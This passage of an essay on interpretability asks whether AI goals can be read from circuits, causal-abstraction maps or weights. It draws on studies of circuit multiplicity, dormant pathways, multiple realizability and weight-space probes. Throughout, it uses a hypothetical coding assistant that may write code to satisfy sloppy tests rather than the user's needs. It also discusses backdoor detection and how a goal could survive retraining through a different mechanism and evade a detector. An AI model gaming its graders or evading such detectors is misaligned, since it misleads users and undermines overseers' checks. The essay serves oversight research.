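Networks this small may be unrepresentative. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when one network performed several tasks. But the reduction levelled off after four tasks, and larger networks had more explanations. Their experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in a large model that performs many tasks.

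Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to prefer "Mary" to "John". After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both circuits got every example right with the rest of the model switched off. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Circuits also differed without the penalty. Twenty searches that differed only in their random starting point produced circuits with just 20 connections in common.

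Chen and colleagues used a different search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of just choosing the right name. Under this stricter requirement, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. Some of the differences between circuits therefore come from using a looser requirement.

Modern language models show something similar at the level of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar. When Yavuz gave 12 selected neurons the activations they have when the question is who the main character is, the models usually switched to "Simba". Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed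 the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer. The result shows several ways to push a model to the same answer, which is a weaker finding than several complete algorithms.

### Could researchers choose the simplest circuit?

If many circuits correctly describe a network, researchers could choose the one with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

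Chen and colleagues looked for the simplest circuit they could find, and got one with three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. When they removed any one of the three from the full model, accuracy stayed above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. So the three connections matter, though none is indispensable. When they split the task by the order in which the names appear, they again found small circuits that worked well, but these used none of the three. The smallest circuit usefully summarizes one way to do the task, but its size isn't evidence that the full model does it that way.

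### Does it matter if several explanations work?

A pragmatic reply is that a network's circuit description need not be unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects "One True Decomposition" of a network and would judge each way of dividing it up by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. By that standard, two circuit descriptions that meet these aims equally well are equally good.

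Finding several circuits for one task seems harmless in some cases. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words generally worked on common words too, and the researchers could swap internal activations between the two kinds of input without disrupting the task. They also trained small networks to follow two rules that did use different parts of the network, and their tests detected the difference. So the similar results on the copying task probably reflect one mechanism that the search sampled in different ways.

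*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as how to score a circuit and how to switch off the rest of the model, using only settings from published software. Of the resulting circuits, 48% attributed most of the computation to the model's early layers and 44% to its late layers. The circuits also got different examples right, with agreement of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly disagreement between bad descriptions, because many of the smallest circuits did little better than guessing. Agreement was almost as low among the large, accurate circuits, but these made few errors to compare. Mahale studied only one model and one task. The result is compatible with that of Makou and colleagues, who used a single search method, because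 whether circuits are interchangeable or contradictory may depend on the analyst's choices.

### Why the pragmatic reply is weaker for goals

The pragmatic reply is strongest when rival explanations agree about every possible case. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two versions of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but always predict the same motion. An engineer can use whichever is easier. The XOR circuits are similar in this respect, because the task has only four basic inputs and every perfect circuit gets all four right.

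Researchers measure circuit error on a sample because nobody can try every input to an assistant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the same data can diverge arbitrarily on new data. Suppose the developers find two circuits for the invoice task. One produces the code from the pattern that tracks the user's request, and the other produces it from the pattern that tracks the tests. On every request in the sample, the code that the user needs is also the code that passes the tests, so both circuits have zero error. But their predictions can differ when the tests are sloppy, so choosing the more convenient circuit would also mean choosing between H1 and H2 for convenience.

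The developers wanted the explanation so they could predict what the assistant would do with sloppy tests before it faced any. A pragmatist could fairly say that one of these circuits must predict badly and so fails the pragmatist's own standard, but the developers can't tell which one until they have seen the assistant face sloppy tests.

The researchers don't need a unique circuit, as long as the circuits that survive their tests agree on the one point that divides H1 from H2. If every accurate circuit they can find depends on the pattern for the tests, and none works from the request alone, then which circuit is right matters little for identifying the goal. To check this, they would have to search deliberately for rival circuits, as Chen and colleagues did, because a single search returns only one circuit and doesn't show whether others exist.

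The intervention that sets the user's wishes against the grader's could also rule out rival circuit descriptions, but it requires an alignment map that specifies which activations hold the request and which hold the tests. If researchers may use any map, even an algorithm unrelated to the network can pass the intervention test.

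## Can any algorithm be found in any network?

To say that a network runs an algorithm, researchers must map the network's states to the algorithm's steps. Philosophers noticed decades ago that if any mapping is allowed, almost anything runs any program.

### The rock and the wall

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. One such program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. Over four seconds a rock passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄, which differ slightly because its atoms keep moving. If A stands for "r₁ or r₃" and B for "r₂ or r₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. A different grouping would fit a different program. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that, by the usual definition of running a program, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of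 molecular movements in the wall matched WordStar's structure.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in other circumstances. If someone had pressed a different key, WordStar would have shown a different letter. Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually passed through, and gives no reason to think the rock would have followed the program if someone had kicked it.

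An object that gave the right outputs and kept a full record of its inputs could still qualify too easily as running a program, because a mapping could group the possible records in any way. Chalmers therefore also required that when a program's state has several parts, each part should correspond to a separate part of the object.

### Swapping a carried one

Interpretability researchers have their own version of these requirements, called causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat a simple algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network when interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have matching effects.

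An algorithm for adding two-digit numbers can use one variable to record whether to carry a one. It carries for 27 + 64, which equals 91, but not for 18 + 11. If researchers run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but use the carry value from 18 + 11, it outputs 81. To test a language model for this algorithm, they run the model on 27 + 64, replace the activations thought to store the carry with those from 18 + 11, and check whether it also answers 81.

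The carry may be spread across several neurons, so researchers first apply the alignment map φ, which here is a reversible function that turns the activations into a new set of numbers. For example, φ might replace a layer's two activations with their sum and difference.

- On 27 + 64 the activations are (0.9, 0.1), so the sum is 1 and the difference is 0.8.
- On 18 + 11 they are (0.3, −0.3), so the sum is 0 and the difference is 0.6.

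If the sum holds the carry, the researchers change the sum from 1 to 0 and keep the difference of 0.8. Converting back gives activations of (0.4, −0.4), and the model continues from those values.

Researchers rarely know φ in advance, so in distributed alignment search they train it until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. They then measure IIA, the share of matching outputs, on new swaps. They have therefore optimised the map to pass the test, and a pass is informative only if the map could have failed. Even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

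### A test that cannot fail

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, they can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
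- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with some to spare.
- The network already gives the right answers.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that language models of the usual design meet the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

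The proof builds the map in two stages. Each input produces different activations, so the activations identify the input. The map can therefore recode them so that each new number identifies the input by itself, since there are more than enough real numbers to give every input in a list its own. The input determines the algorithm's variables, so the number assigned to the carry determines the carry, along with everything else about the sum.

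A swap then combines numbers from two inputs, and no ordinary input produces that combination. The map must still convert it back into activations, but nothing constrains which ones. For 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, the map can assign activations that make the network output 81. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map does the same for every other combination, so it amounts to a table of the algorithm's answers, much like Block's conversation machine. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. Chalmers had the same worry about an object that merely records its inputs.

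### Finding algorithms in random networks

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could, using small reversible neural networks as alignment maps.

In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, which only compute weighted sums of activations, this algorithm fitted the trained network's early layers much better than its third. With the more flexible maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network does the comparison. The flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would get about 50%.

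Another algorithm, which copies the first item and works out the rest at the end, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When the researchers used only 1,000 training examples, a flexible map did fit that algorithm, with over 99% IIA on those same examples. So the maps they trained were probably too small to hold the table that the proof describes.

They also used the Mary-and-John task, with an algorithm that records whether the giver is the first or second person named and then picks the other. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem requires a network that does the task, but only so that the network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes. These tests always involved a swap, so that requirement didn't apply.

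Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The largest model, with 410 million weights, started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained. This suggests that training made the relevant information easier to extract. Sutter and colleagues find that interpretation tempting but say they have no formal argument for it.

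Testing the map on new names distinguishes the networks more clearly. In the main experiments, the map was trained and tested on examples with the same names. When the test used different names, the flexible map failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. A map that mostly stores answers for particular names doesn't work on new ones. This check distinguishes a network that can do the task from one that can't, but the experiment didn't test whether it can distinguish between two algorithms that a trained network might be running.

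### Are linear maps the answer?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. A weighted sum can't contain a large table of answers, so a high score becomes hard to get and therefore informative. But a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network runs if the network doesn't encode the relevant information linearly.

Researchers disagree about how often networks represent variables non-linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do have them. A representation that looks non-linear may also turn out to be linear, as the Othello board did when researchers relabelled the discs. But Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represent numbers along a helix.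 They call the problem a dilemma because linear maps may miss non-linear representations, more flexible maps can find structure the network doesn't have, and no principle determines how much flexibility is right. Researchers who use probes never settled a similar argument about how complex a probe should be.

Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which operations on the system we allow as evidence. The same problem arose with Putnam's rock. A rule against gerrymandered mappings solves it, but the rule needs a justification, and for neural networks the justification has to come from evidence about how they store information.

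### Dormant pathways

Linear maps may not be safe either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network that just copies a number x. It has three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. h₁ stores x but connects to nothing, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. A run with x = 1 has h = (1, 0, 1), and a run with x = 5 has h = (5, 0, 5). If we replace the first run's component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with the second run's, the first run's units become (3, 2, 1) and its output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in h₁ pushes h₂ away from 0, which opens a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The output would also be 5 if this direction did carry the number.

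Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task. They trained a direction to carry the order of the names in a part of the network that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, yet swapping all the activations in that part slightly increased the preference. When they removed the component of the direction that can't affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's main channel between layers behaved quite differently, with a reduction of 140.7% before this step and 127.5% after it. (Anything above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.)

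Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a real network's inputs naturally cause some variation in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation will usually include some of that variation. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, while their own studies routinely find much higher IIA, such as about 85% for a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so a single part that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

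Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ineffective component is a bad test, because in the three-unit network it rejects even h₃. By their calculation, the swap that should give 5 then gives only 1.8. They get 1.8 because they don't rescale what remains of the direction to full length. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, but it does the same for the dormant direction, so the test can't distinguish h₃ from the dormant direction in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a simple example, since rotating the three units gives the dormant direction the role of h₃. They think a real network is different, because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

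The two sides' views were fairly close, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 version of the original paper. Both sides accept that the swap changes the output, but they disagree about whether a pathway that only the swap activates belongs in an account of how the network works. Such a pathway is little help in predicting what a model will do when nobody is editing its activations.

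### A rule of grammar that nobody follows

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, extends the worry to pathways that a network does use. It proves that a linear map can pass the test by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into groups and one that steers the output, provided the groups are far enough apart. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

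To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that English doesn't have, in which the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A language model has no reason to follow this rule. Yet the researchers trained a map that was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and using it to swap the subject's gender strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs. The model has a representation of gender and a direction that controls verbs, and the map connected the two.

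The grammar result is implausible, but the same thing happened with the carried 1 in addition. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it, while the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the swap test. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, about as little as when they deleted two random dimensions. The model therefore probably doesn't use that variable to add, although this isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. It may still have a carry variable somewhere else, perhaps in a non-linear form.

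### What it takes to implement a goal

Suppose the developers of the invoice assistant propose two algorithms. Algorithm U writes code for the order the user needs, and algorithm G writes code for the order the grader will check for. On ordinary requests, both write the same code as the assistant. If the theorem's other conditions hold, one unrestricted map fits U perfectly and another fits G perfectly. "The assistant implements G" would then be true of any competent assistant, including one that aims to help, so it would not be evidence for H2.

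Restricting the maps makes the claim substantive again, but it requires a bridge assumption about how the assistant encodes information. This assumption doesn't mention goals, so supporters of H1 and H2 could both accept it. But it can still bias the comparison. If the assistant encodes the user's need linearly and the grader's check non-linearly, a search limited to linear maps will find U and miss G, regardless of which one determines the code.

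Parasite features could cause the opposite mistake. A helpful assistant might represent what the grader will check without using that information, and use a separate direction to control the order of the invoices. A linear map could combine the two, and a swap would then reverse the order as H2 predicts, even though H1 is true.

The developers can guard against this by choosing the kind of map before they see any results and using it for both algorithms. They can also test that kind of map on a copy of the assistant with random weights, and on an absurd algorithm, such as one that orders the invoices by the length of the user's name. If the absurd algorithm also passes, a pass for G is only weak evidence for G. The maps should also work on kinds of request and grader that were not in their training examples, and deleting the variable they find should change what the assistant does.

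If G passed all these checks while U and the absurd algorithm failed, the developers would have good evidence that the variable they found determines the order of the invoices in this assistant. They would still have to show that the variable represents the grader's check and not the user's wishes. A differently trained assistant could also pursue the same goal through a mechanism that their map doesn't fit.

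## What can a mechanism show if one goal can be built in many ways?

Developers who have traced one assistant's goal to a mechanism will want to use what they learned on the next assistant. That works only if the same goal tends to come with the same mechanism. Philosophers of mind have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this is true of states such as pain and hunger. If many different mechanisms can produce one function or mental state, philosophers call that function or state multiply realizable.

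### Hunger in mammals and octopuses

The argument began as an attack on the theory that every mental state is a particular state of the brain, just as water is H₂O. Putnam argued in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that, if this theory is true, mammals, reptiles and octopuses in pain must all share a physical and chemical brain state that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The same must hold for every other mental state, so a single exception would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that there was one, perhaps hunger.

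He proposed instead that pain and hunger are functional states, defined by how they respond to the senses, lead to other states and affect behaviour. We call an animal thirsty if it looks for water and stops looking once it has drunk, whatever tissue makes it do so. Fodor (1974) extended the idea to other sciences and argued that psychology and economics need not reduce to physics. *Linguistics as a "special science"* (Elffers, 2019) quotes Fodor's example of monetary exchange, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signed cheque. Physics has no single category that covers all of these.

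The mechanism can also change within one system over time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes. An assistant might use one mechanism to please its graders when it writes code and another when it writes essays.

Critics reply that real cases are rarer than this suggests. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, point out that neuroscientists identify brain areas by comparing species, relying partly on what each area does. They also suspect that psychological states are being described broadly and brain states in detail. Human and octopus hunger look alike when described broadly, but so do the brain processes behind them, and a detailed description shows differences in both.

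The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a disputed case in which researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, apparently using this hearing area. But they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and the area had developed some of the anatomy of a visual one. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, conclude that good evidence for multiple realizability is harder to find than most philosophers have assumed.

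The point about scale applies to AI goals too. "Pleases its grader" could describe both an assistant that cares about test results and one that cares about a reviewer's ratings. If the two assistants have different mechanisms, that may be because they have different goals.

### One mechanism, many goals

If a goal can be built in many ways, the absence of one mechanism doesn't rule out the goal. Finding that mechanism can still be good evidence of the goal, but it is much weaker evidence if systems without the goal have the mechanism just as often.

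If a goal can be built in many ways, interpretability researchers who fail to find a familiar mechanism for it have only weak evidence that the goal is absent. Finding the mechanism is also weak evidence about which goal is present if the same mechanism can serve many goals.

A planner is a clear example of a mechanism that can serve many goals. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post on AI alignment, separates a goal-directed agent into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. A maze-solver might behave the same whether it follows good rules of thumb or searches the paths systematically. The same search procedure could also look for either the cheese or the exit, depending on its target. Suppose the developers find a circuit in the invoice assistant that compares several possible programs and picks the best. Both H1 and H2 would predict such a circuit,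 and they differ only on whether the best program is the one that helps the user or the one that scores well.

The same goes for an internal model of the grader. A helpful assistant could also use one, for example to explain to the user why a test had failed. So the developers have to find out which other parts of the assistant depend on that model, and in which situations.

There might also be no separate goal to find. The post only conjectures that an agent which behaves as if it had a simple goal will represent that goal explicitly. An assistant could instead please its graders through many habits, none of which involves a representation of a grader.

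### An experiment with a thousand networks

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) tested whether a goal leaves a recognisable trace in a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, which compute only weighted sums, on one of two tasks. Each task was to tell apart two clouds of random points, and the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. A straight boundary could separate the clouds perfectly, so training was certain to succeed.

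Rajcic and Søgaard then trained probes on raw weights instead of activations to predict which task each network had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. They concluded that nothing inside a network uniquely identifies its goal. They argue that, for most problems, so many mechanisms can implement each goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They concede that the choice of probe could explain the result, but they think there is a deeper reason because both kinds failed.

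A "goal" here is just a training task, and a network that sorts points doesn't want anything in the ordinary sense. But if even the task left no trace in the weights, we would be unlikely to find goals there.

### The same network in a different order

One possible explanation for the failure has little to do with goals. A network's hidden units, which lie between its input and its output, have no natural order. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two hidden units that compute 2x and 5x. Its output is 3 times the first unit plus 1 times the second, which is 11x. Its weights, in order, are 2, 5, 3, 1. If we swap the two units, the list becomes 5, 2, 1, 3, but the output is still 11x.

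Ten hidden units can be put in 3,628,800 orders without changing the function the network computes. Networks that start from different random weights may end up with different orders, so the weight in a given position may do a different job in each network. A probe that reads the weights as a plain list would therefore match up weights that may not correspond. According to *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), a central challenge in training classifiers to read other networks' weights is that different weights can represent the same function.

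Linear networks have even more freedom. Let W₁ be the grid of weights from the input to the hidden units, and W₂ the grid from the hidden units to the output. Leaving aside any constants that the network adds, its output is W₂W₁x. For any reversible matrix R,

(W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁) = W₂W₁,

because R⁻¹ and R cancel. Reordering the units is one choice of R, but R can also stretch them or mix them together, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function. The product W₂W₁ is the same for all of them. In the small example it is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11, whichever unit comes first. A probe that reads the product might therefore succeed where one that reads the raw weights fails.

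This may not be what happened, since a network without a hidden layer has nothing to reorder, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't report how many layers their networks had. Alternatively, one function may have solved both tasks. If the clouds were centred on −1 and 1 in one task and on −2 and 2 in the other, the rule "is the number positive?" would work for both. Networks trained on different tasks could then be identical, and no probe could tell them apart. One mechanism would then serve two goals, which is the reverse of what Rajcic and Søgaard infer. Running the probes again on the products would help distinguish these explanations.

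### What other researchers have read from weights

Other experiments show how much the choice of description can matter. In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), each network had learned to reproduce one image of a handwritten digit, starting from its own random weights. A classifier then had to name the digit from the network's weights. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

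| How the classifier handled the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read them as a plain list | 17.6% |
| Read them as a list, with reordered copies added to its training data | 29.3% |
| Read them after an algorithm had matched up the hidden units across networks | 59.0% |
| Used a design whose answer cannot depend on the order of the units | 85.7% |

The information was in the weights all along, but a classifier that read them as a plain list found very little of it.

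*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the point about products. A LoRA is a small add-on that adapts a large model to new data by adding the product of two thin matrices to the model's existing weights. As with W₁ and W₂, the two matrices can change while their product stays the same. Putterman and colleagues adapted an image generator 2,046 times, each time on a different selection from ten classes of image, and used classifiers to predict which classes each version had been trained on. A classifier given the two matrices separately was right 49.6% of the time, about the same as chance, while one given their product was right 88.9% of the time.

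No description was best for every question. Putterman and colleagues also tried a summary of the product called its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs. From this summary, a classifier correctly predicted how many classes a generator had been trained on 73.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% from the full product. But the summary was much worse than the full product for predicting which classes they were. One reason may be that a matrix and its negative have the same singular values but can have completely different effects.

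For language models, classifiers could predict how capable a model was from its weights much more easily than they could identify what it had learned from. Given the weights of an add-on to a 1.5-billion-weight model, the best classifier identified the sources of the add-on's training questions only 62.5% of the time, but several classifiers predicted almost perfectly how well the adapted model would score on a science test.

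Classifiers sometimes succeed with raw lists of weights, which counts against blaming every failure on the order of the units. *MLDS* (Clemens, 2021) used thousands of small networks, each trained to imitate one of five simple machines. Three of four standard classifiers identified the machine 99 to 100% of the time from a plain list of the network's 4,364 weights. One possible reason is that inputs and outputs have a fixed order, so the weights next to them stay comparable between networks. Shared starting weights, if the networks had them, would also have helped. With 100 machines that were more complicated, the best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

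Clemens also looked for backdoors. Some networks imitated a machine in which a secret sequence of three commands reversed the next three outputs. For three of the five machines, the best classifier could tell these networks from normal ones at least 99% of the time. For another, called SingleInvert, no classifier got above 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that reliably detects a backdoor in one kind of network can therefore miss a similar one in another.

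A readable trace may also reflect how a network was trained more than what it does. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 image networks with randomly chosen settings and found that even a short run of consecutive weights contained a great deal of information about those settings. The method for choosing the starting weights left the most distinctive trace.

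These studies give reason not to conclude from failed probes that goals leave no trace. They are less encouraging about reading an assistant's goal from its weights, because the classifiers learned from hundreds or thousands of networks whose correct answers the researchers already knew, and nobody has that many assistants with known goals.

Multiplying out the matrices also discards information about how the network computes its outputs. The product keeps only the network's function, meaning what it outputs for every input. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) separates properties that depend only on a network's function from those that depend on its particular weights. Which of two tasks a network can do depends only on its function, so the product preserves that information, but it would hide which of two routes an assistant takes to the same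 code.

The highest score on the digit networks came from a method that ignored the weights. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) ran each network on 128 specially chosen inputs, classified the outputs, and got 98.4% right. This is a behavioural test and has the same limits as any other.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Biologists face the same uncertainty about nerve cells. A small group of neurons in the lobster produces a steady three-phase rhythm called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three cells and seven connections. They tried five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each connection, which gave 20,250,000 combinations.

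Of these circuits, 4,047,375 (20%) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. The rhythms of 452,516 circuits (2.2%) were within the range for real animals on all 15 features. One pair of circuits had very similar rhythms, but every strength the researchers compared differed at least threefold between them.

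So a correct rhythm revealed little about most of the connections behind it. Even a perfect wiring diagram would not have been enough to predict the rhythm, because circuits with identical connections could produce quite different rhythms if their cells had different electrical properties.

The connection from the cell called LP to the one called PY was an exception. Prinz and colleagues tried strengths of up to 100 units for it, but it was stronger than 3 units in only 0.1% of the circuits that matched real lobsters. It is also weak in the living animal. A biologist who found it to be strong would have good reason to doubt that the circuit could produce the rhythm, whatever the other connections were like.

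Counting the settings that work doesn't show how often real lobsters use each one, since evolution and growth may reach only a few. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulated circuits is the right way to find out. A later simulation, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), partly addresses this by evolving circuits instead of trying every combination. Even among circuits with similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values. So a search that rewards only the right rhythm can also produce very different circuits, at least in simulation.

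### Evidence that mechanisms converge

Systems that develop separately sometimes end up with the same mechanism. Putnam himself mentioned the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which have almost identical structures although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. He allowed that pain might likewise have the same physical basis in species that evolved separately, although he thought this an ambitious hypothesis.

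The most relevant evidence from AI concerns emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied versions of the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had become misaligned in this way. They took the difference between one version's average activations on misaligned and acceptable answers as a "misalignment direction". Removing that direction from other versions, including some trained on different harmful data, also greatly reduced their misaligned answers.

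This is evidence of convergence, since nothing in the training required the different versions to use the same direction. But the misaligned versions all began as the same model, with their hidden units in the same order and the same concepts to draw on, and this shared origin may explain much of the similarity. Putterman and colleagues note that researchers can merge separate adaptations of one model by simple methods, while models trained from scratch are harder to merge because their units are in different orders.

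For networks trained from scratch, the evidence is more mixed. Chughtai and colleagues, who studied the networks that combine shuffles of cards, reported that separately trained networks all used solutions from one mathematical family. Which of those solutions a network used, and the order in which it learned them, seemed arbitrary. Other researchers have since revised the group's account of the algorithm, but it is still plausible that networks share a general method and differ in the details that a detector would have to recognise.

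### What carries over to the next assistant

If the next assistant is another adaptation of the same base model, the developers can reasonably start with the direction they have already found, but they should check that changing it still has the expected effect. If the new assistant was trained from scratch, the direction is useless as it stands, because activation number 200 in one model has no particular connection to activation number 200 in the other. The developers can still reuse their procedure by collecting new examples in which the user's wishes and the grader's approval conflict, fitting new probes, and repeating the interventions.

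If developers look for the familiar mechanism behind a goal and don't find it, the assistant may still have that goal through a different mechanism. Suppose that 50 out of 100 assistants aim to please their graders, and 20 of those 50 do so through the mechanism the developers know. A perfect detector for that mechanism would clear 80 assistants, but 30 of them would still aim to please their graders. The probability that a cleared assistant has that goal would be 37.5%, down from 50% before the test. If 48 of the 50 used the known mechanism, it would fall to about 4%. Evidence of convergence matters because it bears on how many of the assistants with a goal use the known mechanism, and nobody knows that share for the goals of real assistants.

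The share could also change if developers retrained every assistant that the detector flagged until it passed. Some assistants might lose the goal, but others might keep it and pursue it through a different mechanism. The detector would then become less informative the more developers relied on it.

Researchers would do better to look for something that every version of the goal needs, as the lobster's rhythm seems to need a weak connection from LP to PY. One candidate is a difference in how the assistant responds internally to sloppy and strict tests, which any assistant needs if it cheats only on sloppy ones. If researchers didn't find this difference using methods that had found it in other assistants known to cheat, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of cheating than the absence of one familiar pattern. Finding the difference would be weaker evidence for cheating, because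 a helpful assistant might also notice sloppy tests so it can warn the user.

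## When does an internal representation count as a goal?

Suppose the developers have found the pattern that tracks sloppy tests, given it a fair label and confirmed that the code depends on it. They still don't know whether the assistant wants to exploit such tests or to warn the user about them. To find out, they need a bridge assumption about how wanting something differs from having information about it.

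### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers distinguishes the concepts that are active in a system from the propositions it forms with them and the attitudes it takes to those propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of active concepts would be the same in both cases. Likewise, "satisfy" and "grader" could be active in the invoice assistant because it represents "satisfy the grader" or because it represents "help the user even if that doesn't satisfy the grader".

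To identify the proposition, researchers have to find out how the network joins its concepts. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that does this for simple statements about where people live. One probe picks out names, another picks out countries, and a third detects which name the network has tied to which country. Together, the probes can recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for kinds of statement that researchers have built probes for.

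Showing that a system represents a complete proposition doesn't settle what attitude the system takes toward it. The assistant might believe that the grader will run only three tests, want this to be true, or suppose it in order to work out what would follow. Probes are better suited to detecting beliefs than desires. The Othello researchers could check their labels against the board. To train a probe for what a network wants, they would have needed examples already labelled with what it wants.

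Some feature labels may not name an attitude. Chalmers mentions a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled "sycophancy", that is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can be sycophantic without aiming to be, or even having the concept, so the feature's activity alone doesn't show whether it marks a goal of flattering or a habit of it.

### What a goal does

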